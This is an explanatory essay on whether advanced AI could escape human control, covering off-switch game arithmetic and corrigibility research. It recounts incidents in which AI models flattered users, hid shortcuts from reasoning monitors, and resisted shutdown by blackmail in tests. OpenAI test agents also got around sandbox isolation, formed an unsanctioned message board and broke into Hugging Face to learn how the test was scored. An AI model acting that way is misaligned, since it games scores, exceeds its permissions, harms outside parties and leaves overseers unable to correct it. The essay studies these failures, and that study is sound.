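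| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power seeking: some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

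Carlsmith's estimates support the sceptics more than his conclusion suggests. He thought it more likely than not that safe systems would not be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. He also gave humanity a 60 percent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. He was more pessimistic about deployment, because he expected that if alignment did prove difficult, less responsible developers would go ahead and put pressure on the rest. If we assume that such systems are possible and that the incentives to build them exist, multiplying his last four estimates gives about 10 percent.

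Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He warned that dividing an argument into many steps can push the final probability down, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. He also noted a possible bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

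In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, and the double-digit figure from 2025 is consistent with that. He gave no new probabilities for the separate premises either time, so he may have raised the estimate because he trusted developers less or because he expected powerful AI to arrive sooner.

### Bengio's replies to "no worry" arguments

In July 2024 Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which answers the objections he had heard in a year of debates, many of them with his friend LeCun. He argues that the burden of proof is on those who see nothing to worry about, and that they need very strong evidence because the stakes are so high and nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine behave as its developers intend.

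One of his replies is to people who think corporations will design only well-behaved AI. He agrees that companies should prefer safe products, but says profit and a culture of moving fast can lead them to neglect safety. His examples are fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug with terrible side effects. He adds that when the future is this uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves they will find a good enough solution in time.

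Bengio had underestimated the danger himself. In a talk called *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled reading several books on AI safety without taking the arguments seriously. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He knew the arguments and had the expertise to judge them, so neither ignorance nor stupidity explains his earlier view.

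Bengio also doubts that laws and written rules will be enough. Suppose people give an AI system a main goal and a safety specification, probably in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reading of the specification, there is no problem. If the two conflict, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will probably find a reading of the specification that fits its wording but defeats its purpose, as teams of lawyers do for companies. Legislators can patch a law after a company exploits it, but he isn't sure that people would get many chances to patch the rules for a superintelligence.

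In 2019 LeCun expressed the hope that good AI systems would defeat bad ones. Bengio answers that the attacker may have the advantage. A rogue system could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, before defenders had found a cure. People are reluctant to use such weapons because they might catch the disease themselves, which a machine cannot do.

Bengio's standard of proof depends partly on how much risk he will accept. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of harm on the scale of extinction, which he argues is far too high to dismiss. He later told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even a 1 percent chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. A sceptic could agree with much of his account of corporate behaviour and still think he asks for more certainty than is possible with any new technology.

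### Russell, Bengio and Christiano on the main cause

Advocates disagree about what most needs to change. Russell blames the standard practice of giving machines fixed objectives. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he argued that economists who study externalities make essentially the same point, because an externality is something the objective leaves out and the optimiser damages. If he is right, a generous developer with no competitors could still cause a disaster by following the standard practice.

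Bengio worries more about the people in control. He wrote in the same thread that "humans can easily do stupid things" and that this can be dangerous without superintelligence. He argued that powerful people and companies can also be misaligned with the common good, such as when companies lie to sell cigarettes or oil, and that AI makes this worse by concentrating power in fewer hands. He wanted to keep any person, company or machine from becoming too powerful, and to fine companies that harm the common good even when they break no specific law. LeCun conceded that societies sometimes fail to correct companies and governments, and he called such failures a more immediate threat to humanity's existence than AI.

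By 2024 Bengio had added that a small minority of people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself, perhaps because they value intelligence over humanity. He wanted governments to be able to require AI companies to put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards. He wrote that solving the technical problem would not be absolutely necessary if every country and company could be trusted to avoid dangerous experiments.

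Paul Christiano blames the way developers train their systems. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On November 9, 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody, including the US president, could stop them.

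*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that because developers reward high scores, training produces models that pursue high scores, some of which cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the next step of Christiano's argument, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a system comes to treat the rules and the people who impose them as obstacles. A developer could therefore ask for the right thing and still train a system to pursue something else.

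Christiano said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he offered no quantitative model for his warning. He hoped the real figure was much lower, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. He may have become more worried since then. In November he put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from one half in September.

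The harm so far gives only limited support to such a large forecast. In October, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano described the damage from the Hugging Face break-in and similar events as very small. He was concerned about what the same behaviour would do in much more powerful systems. He also expected training from human feedback to break down at some point, and said it was unclear which alternatives would work.

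Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that an agent trained to maximise long-term reward has an incentive to take control of that reward and keep people from interfering. Developers could make the agent pessimistic, train it to imitate people or limit it to short-term goals, but each of these remedies appears to make it less capable, so even developers who understand the problem could be tempted to skip them. Cohen concludes that countries will have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

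### How much five routes add

Any one of the five routes could lead to a dangerous deployment, so a sceptic who rules out one still has to address the others. For example, making companies pay for the harm they cause would not stop a developer who believes that a faulty safeguard works. A perfect test would correct that belief, but it would not stop someone who knows the risk and accepts it.

A long list of arguments can also make a case look stronger than it is. Ngo (2019) writes in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that more arguments for a conclusion generally make it more likely, but that their quality matters much more than their number. He treats the growing number of arguments for AI safety as weak evidence against their quality.

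The combined risk depends on how much the routes overlap. If each of the five had a 10 percent chance of leading to a dangerous deployment and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 41 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent. The real routes overlap considerably. A company that stands to make billions is more willing to take risks, and its staff may also find it easier to believe that their safeguards work. Treating these as separate dangers would count much of the same commercial pressure twice.

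Sceptics have a further reply that applies to all five routes. A dangerous deployment becomes a catastrophe only if people then fail to correct it for long enough that the damage becomes permanent. In probabilities,

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous deployment) × P(correction fails, given such a deployment).

If people failed to correct the problem in only 1 percent of the futures that contain a dangerous deployment, the risk of catastrophe by these routes would be at most 1 percent, however many routes there were. Carlsmith quotes a version of this reply from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same way. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that people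 fix problems as they arise, and he grants that this has worked for thousands of inventions. But he doubts that it will keep working if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt.

Carlsmith answers that the people and incentives that produced the dangerous deployment would still be there during the correction. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to lie only when nobody will catch it. Other developers may understand the problem but carry on because their rivals do. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions remain an unsolved problem. But he also notes that people have held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from much nuclear power.

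The five routes make it plausible that competent people could deploy a dangerous system, but whether catastrophe follows depends on whether people find the faults in time to fix them. Christiano thinks there may be little time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw a material risk of takeover within six to 18 months. If progress is gradual, as Garfinkel assumes, developers would have much longer to learn from small failures before a large one.

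## Can safeguards simply be written into the machine?

Simple arithmetic is enough to test LeCun's claim that a few terms in the objective would keep Russell's coffee robot safe.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that its objective contains nothing else. There is a 1 percent chance that a human will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is sure to deliver the coffee, for an expected value of 1. A robot that maximises expected value will disable the human, even though it gains only 0.01.

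Now the developer subtracts 0.02 for disabling a human. Disabling the human is then worth 0.98, so the robot does better by leaving the human alone. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun remarked that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. He is right in this example, because staying switched on is worth only 0.01 to the robot, less than the 0.02 penalty.

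But the robot may have another way to protect itself that the developer didn't think of, such as locking the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch.

| What the robot does | Chance of coffee | Penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 99% | none | 0.99 |
| Disables the human | 100% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 100% | none | 1.00 |

The developer can add a term about locking doors, but the robot might then hide, or copy its program to another machine. A simple term fixes a known fault, as LeCun says, but Russell is right that it won't fix faults nobody has foreseen. LeCun also wanted people to be able to add new terms later. That would solve the problem if somebody noticed the locked door and could still change the objective, but the door might keep them from reaching the robot.

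The size of the penalty matters too. If the human becomes suspicious and the chance of a shutdown rises to 5 percent, leaving the human alone is worth 0.95, and disabling the human, at 0.98, is again the better choice. Longer tasks make the gain from disabling the human much greater. Suppose the robot must deliver 1,000 coffees, with a 1 percent chance before each delivery that the human switches it off for good. A robot that leaves the human alone can expect to deliver about 99. A robot that disables the human delivers all 1,000, so the penalty would have to exceed about 901 to deter it. This supports LeCun's warning against open-ended objectives without safeguards. It also limits his first reply to Russell, that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends when the coffee arrives, because a robot with a long list of deliveries still has more to make.

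A developer could try to write one general term that covers every way of interfering with the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar attempt by Soares and colleagues in 2015 to add to an agent's objective so that it would accept a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. It reports that, at best, they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

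Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward cannot guarantee all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility. The proof considers an agent that can replace its own reward with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could otherwise earn. The paper proposes using several separate rewards, ranked with safety first, so that no amount of success at a task can make up for a safety breach. LeCun's planned guardrails would work similarly when he treats them as constraints. With ranking, developers do not have to get the size of the penalty right, but they still have to define what counts as a breach.

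### Zador's objection to the violent robot

Zador argued that attacking people is rarely a robot's best plan, because they may retaliate. If disabling the human in the example carries a 5 percent chance that other people will destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, the attack is worth 0.95 even without a penalty, so the robot should accept the 1 percent risk of a shutdown instead. Attacking is the better plan only when retaliation is less likely than the shutdown the attack would prevent, and Zador thought such cases were vanishingly rare.

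Zador's objection is a good argument against expecting coffee robots to kill people. It is weaker against the locked door, which injures nobody and may provoke no retaliation, but still takes control away from people. The same is true of Zador's forcefield, to which Russell replied that people should not want a robot they can't switch off.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell's alternative to fixed objectives is a machine that tries to do what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. He and three other researchers designed the off-switch game, a simple model of why such a machine might not disable its off switch.

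In the game, a robot is considering an act that would be worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can do one of three things:

1. It acts at once without giving the human a say, and the result is worth U.
2. It switches itself off, and the result is worth 0.
3. It announces the act and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes the act is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the act when it is worth +1 and switch the robot off when it is worth −2, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

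The robot gains 0.6 by leaving the decision to the human, and nobody had to write a penalty for disabling the switch or list the ways of disabling it. Locking the door would be as bad a choice as attacking the human, because both would stop the human from preventing a mistake.

In general, the advantage of waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. With a rational human this is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the act could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision also has to carry information. If shutdowns came at random, like lightning strikes, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

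The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability that the act is good at 0.99, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99, a gain of only 0.02. If it is certain the act is good, it gains nothing by waiting.

People also make mistakes, and the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes to make acting alone the better choice. Suppose the human is equally likely to err in either direction. At a probability of 0.7, the human could be wrong up to about 46 percent of the time before the robot did better by acting alone. At 0.99, the limit is about 2 percent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

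Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a machine should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to stop but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine would stop deferring

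Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a little human error removes the incentive to ask first. A digital assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates the booking's value to her at between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer may mislead Rob because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

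Rob could also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. With a 2 percent chance of error, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Her refusal would probably be genuine, but booking against her wishes would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while booking after a mistaken refusal would leave her 45 better off. A machine can therefore have a reason to ask for a human's answer even if it will not obey it. Neth adds that a machine can even have a rational reason to avoid information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts its own ability to learn correctly.

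Neth's main complaint is that whether Rob defers depends on Rob's initial beliefs about what Alice wants. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody had to write down exactly what people want, but these beliefs may be just as hard to specify. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown that programmers' errors in the reward can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that would obey even if only one small, verified part of them worked correctly.

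The machine may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to cover this, with Russell among the authors. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

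| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that completely shares the person's goals should sometimes bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

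In this example, the person benefits from the assistant's independence. But people who see a machine bypass its switch may not be able to tell whether its judgment is better than theirs or its goal is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a further objection, known as fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. But it can refuse to be switched off, find out the colour and then make the paper clips. Its uncertainty about the colour does nothing to correct its goal.

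Russell replied that an AI could be this wrong only if its initial beliefs ruled out the truth. He thought an AI whose idea of human values was off by 0.1 percent would still probably serve people far better than their own efforts. He also rejected the complaint that having a machine learn values only moves the problem elsewhere. He pointed out that writing a method for finding square roots is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

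Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of those values. But he thought every rule anyone knows how to state would lead an AI to values far from what people want, and that the AI would then resist correction. The article concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

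Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed out a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats a machine's deference as depending on both its uncertainty and its sources of information.

Another problem is practical: developers don't normally train chatbots this way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made some progress by training an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had in mind. The assistant had to predict what its partner would do and plan under uncertainty. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. Russell's idea worked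 here even though there were far too many possible goals to list, but a Minecraft assistant has little opportunity to resist its user.

### Safeguards that protect the machine

Some people who discussed the 2019 debate afterwards argued that developers will have to learn to build safeguards because AI won't work without them. An inexperienced robot might jump from too great a height or take itself apart, and a program might overload its own network connection. Parents spend much of a child's first few years preventing similar accidents. On this view, developers will have had years of practice by the time a system is powerful. A team with no experience of safeguards could produce a dangerous AI only if the system became very capable without needing them.

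The usual reply is that these safeguards protect the system, not the people around it. A robot that never falls down the stairs may still push someone down them. Developers may not have to design such protections, because a system can learn them from its reward. After each accident, they can train the next version on its predecessor's actions, marked with a low reward. If the system is only software, they can restore a copy at almost no cost.

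Self-protection is also the instrumental goal that made the coffee robot dangerous. Training a machine to avoid anything that stops it from working could also teach it to avoid the off switch, unless the developers treat a shutdown differently from a fall.

The argument is stronger when early accidents damage something people care about. A developer whose program disrupts other people's computers will probably cut its internet access and learn something about isolating software. General skills in testing and containment may carry over to later systems. But a more capable system may learn to get around a barrier that contained a clumsy one.

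### Models that pursue the score

Developers train language models partly by rewarding high scores, and a score can have loopholes just as a penalty can. Reward hacking means scoring well in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if automatic tests grade a programming task, a model can get full marks by finding a trick that passes the tests instead of writing a program that works. Human graders have a similar weakness. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues that when people can't see everything a system does, training on their ratings can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

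The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how far AI agents can go in pursuit of a score. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another as a safeguard, but they found a way around it that nobody had blocked.

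A penalty can also teach a model to hide the trick, as Google found in October 2026 after accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning.

Written rules have loopholes too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Developers usually write down how a model should behave and train it on examples of that behaviour. Li's team added an earlier stage in which the model read invented memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies that explained the reasons behind the rules.

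The team then tested the models as agents that discover they are about to be shut down and have a chance to blackmail someone, steal data or spy. The extra stage cut the average rate of misbehaviour from 54 to 7 percent in one version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and from 68 to 5 percent in another. An OpenAI method reduced the rates to 14 and 48 percent.

Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm. For example, a model might claim that a rule against irreversible actions required it to prevent its own deletion. Bengio had predicted that a system would find a reading of its rules that fit their wording but defeated their purpose. Vague principles, such as telling the model to behave like an ethical human, did not solve the problem either and worked less well than specific guidance.

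These results partly support both sides. Developers made large improvements with a method they could describe and repeat, as LeCun would expect. But the models still misbehaved in 5 to 7 percent of cases. The team had studied only one form of misbehaviour, and had not tested whether the improvement would last through later reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards high scores.

### Judgement where instructions run out

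OpenAI now tells its models not to rely on rules alone. On October 29, 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants them to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

OpenAI's new Model Spec keeps firm boundaries and has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers give directions within them, and users give directions within both. Minimising harm means respecting the firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

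The Spec therefore combines LeCun's approach with something close to Russell's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning that a model that follows instructions "only literally" will fail in cases people did not fully anticipate. The Spec warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it but should leave the decision to the user. When a request is unclear, the model should ask for clarification where needed. In Neth's example, Rob should ask Alice about the hotel and accept her answer, even if Rob is sure she is wrong.

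Some of the new instructions are meant to close loopholes in advance. A model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or doing it indirectly. It must support attempts to correct it or shut it down. Even if a task looks like a test, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise. That last rule would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

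Mowshowitz welcomed the section on human control but thought many of the new examples had obvious answers and would not teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regretted that OpenAI had lowered the priority of its rule on controlling side effects, so that users can now override it.

After developers write the instructions, a model still has to learn to follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The company is exploring training methods that might help them absorb the Spec's principles.

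### How reassuring is good behaviour?

Sceptics can point out that today's models usually understand what people want. A model asked to shorten an email does not normally return a blank page, even though that would be the shortest possible email. Developers trained these models on large amounts of human writing and on examples of good answers, and the models learned much of what people leave unsaid, so developers did not have to forbid each wrong answer individually. This counts against the idea that a machine will take every request literally unless someone writes down all the exceptions.

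It also weakens one of Yudkowsky's claims. He had argued that nobody knew even how to tell an AI to pursue paper clips under one condition and staples under another. Developers now write instructions in ordinary English, and Li's team changed how models behaved by explaining the reasons for those instructions. Yudkowsky can answer that the models behave well in situations resembling their training, and that he was worried about what a system would do in other situations. The experiment on the Qwen models gives him some support, since they understood the rules well enough to argue their way around them.

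The high rates of misbehaviour in that experiment do not show how often models misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers gave the models both a motive and an opportunity to do harm. Few ordinary requests do that, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter will never see anything similar.

But even a very low rate can matter if a system acts often enough. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of evading human control whenever it would gain by doing so. If agents meet 1,000 such situations and each case is independent, the chance that at least one agent will evade control is about 63 percent. Developers can tolerate that if the result is a ruined file or an embarrassing email, because they can correct the fault. Neth argues that a single refusal to defer could be catastrophic if the machine can make an irreversible change. Present models' good behaviour in ordinary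 use is therefore better evidence that developers can make useful products than that they can prevent every such refusal.

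## Will faults show up in time to be fixed?

LeCun wanted developers to change an objective when its bad effects appear, and Garfinkel expected people to notice a serious problem well before it became catastrophic. Both were relying on iterative engineering, which needs four things:

1. The fault appears, either in a test or in use.
2. Someone recognises it as a fault.
3. The damage is survivable.
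4. The correction reaches the cause.

Suppose a developer has one chance to catch a dangerous fault, and each of these four conditions is 95 percent likely if the others hold. All four will hold about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), so correction will fail in almost one case in five. To keep failures to 1 percent, each condition would have to be about 99.75 percent likely. In practice, developers who overlook a fault or fix it badly can usually try again, but only while the damage remains survivable.

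Three failures at leading developers, all reported since 2025, show how often the four conditions hold.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

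The developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so this reward probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by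 malicious users.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against its testers' vague unease. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial could not have exposed this fault, because it measured what users liked and they liked being flattered. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers came closer to recognising the problem, but they had no figure to weigh against the other measurements.

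OpenAI corrected the mistake much more quickly. It completed the release on April 25 and watched the results for two days. On the night of Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days.

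Five days is a short time, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it supplied. Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same answer. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people the update harmed.

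Restoring the old version removed the symptom but not the cause, so OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the measurements looked good. Its Model Spec had already discouraged flattery, but training worked against that written safeguard.

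The episode mostly supports the sceptics, since a company made a mistake, noticed it within days and changed its methods. But the conditions were favourable. The fault was visible in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI controlled the model, could replace it for everyone and had an earlier version ready.

### When a correction hides the fault

Developers also look for faults by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. A model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down, which gives people a chance to catch it.

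A misapplied penalty can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of faults. According to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, the company accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run. The model discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but it had not necessarily taken fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

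A developer who wants a coffee robot to stop locking the kitchen door might penalise it for writing that it plans to lock the door, rather than for locking it. Penalising the written plan can teach a model to leave out the plan and keep the behaviour. A correction that misses the cause may therefore do more harm than no correction, because it makes the next fault harder to see.

Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If a model leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning, developers cannot find it by reading that reasoning and need another way to detect it.

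### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on the test they were taking. OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came with a longer technical report. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

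OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching the outside world.

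OpenAI had deliberately left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It wanted to learn what the models could do without them, so that it could decide which safeguards they would need. One reason a developer might run a powerful system without safeguards, then, is to find out how dangerous it is.

Some of the test's tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. On July 8, a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could find it, and this grew into the unsanctioned message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

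Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a published description of the test and believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

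OpenAI emphasises the agents' attempts to find solutions online more than METR does, but both accounts say the agents were pursuing a high score. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that goal. Russell described this kind of instrumental goal in 2019, although here it served a test score rather than the system's survival.

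Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and another tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts but went ahead. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

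The damage was survivable, but OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. METR found that activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and it does not know why so many ended then. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement eight days later.

### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
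|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's existence or importance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
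| July 5 | Agents had overloaded a shared software service and gained administrator access to it | Staff took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's accounts | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in on July 20 |

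So the fault appeared almost eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests. People at the company saw it but did not recognise what it meant. On June 27, staff worked out that the agents were using a message board, but the people in charge of the response on July 5 did not know that.

The July 5 repair also did not fix the cause. Staff had closed particular routes out of the sandbox, but the agents still had the habits that had led them to look for a way out. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, and agents created a new one the day after the tests resumed.

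The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were already using the first message board. When OpenAI looked back at the training runs, it found that those habits of cheating and unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

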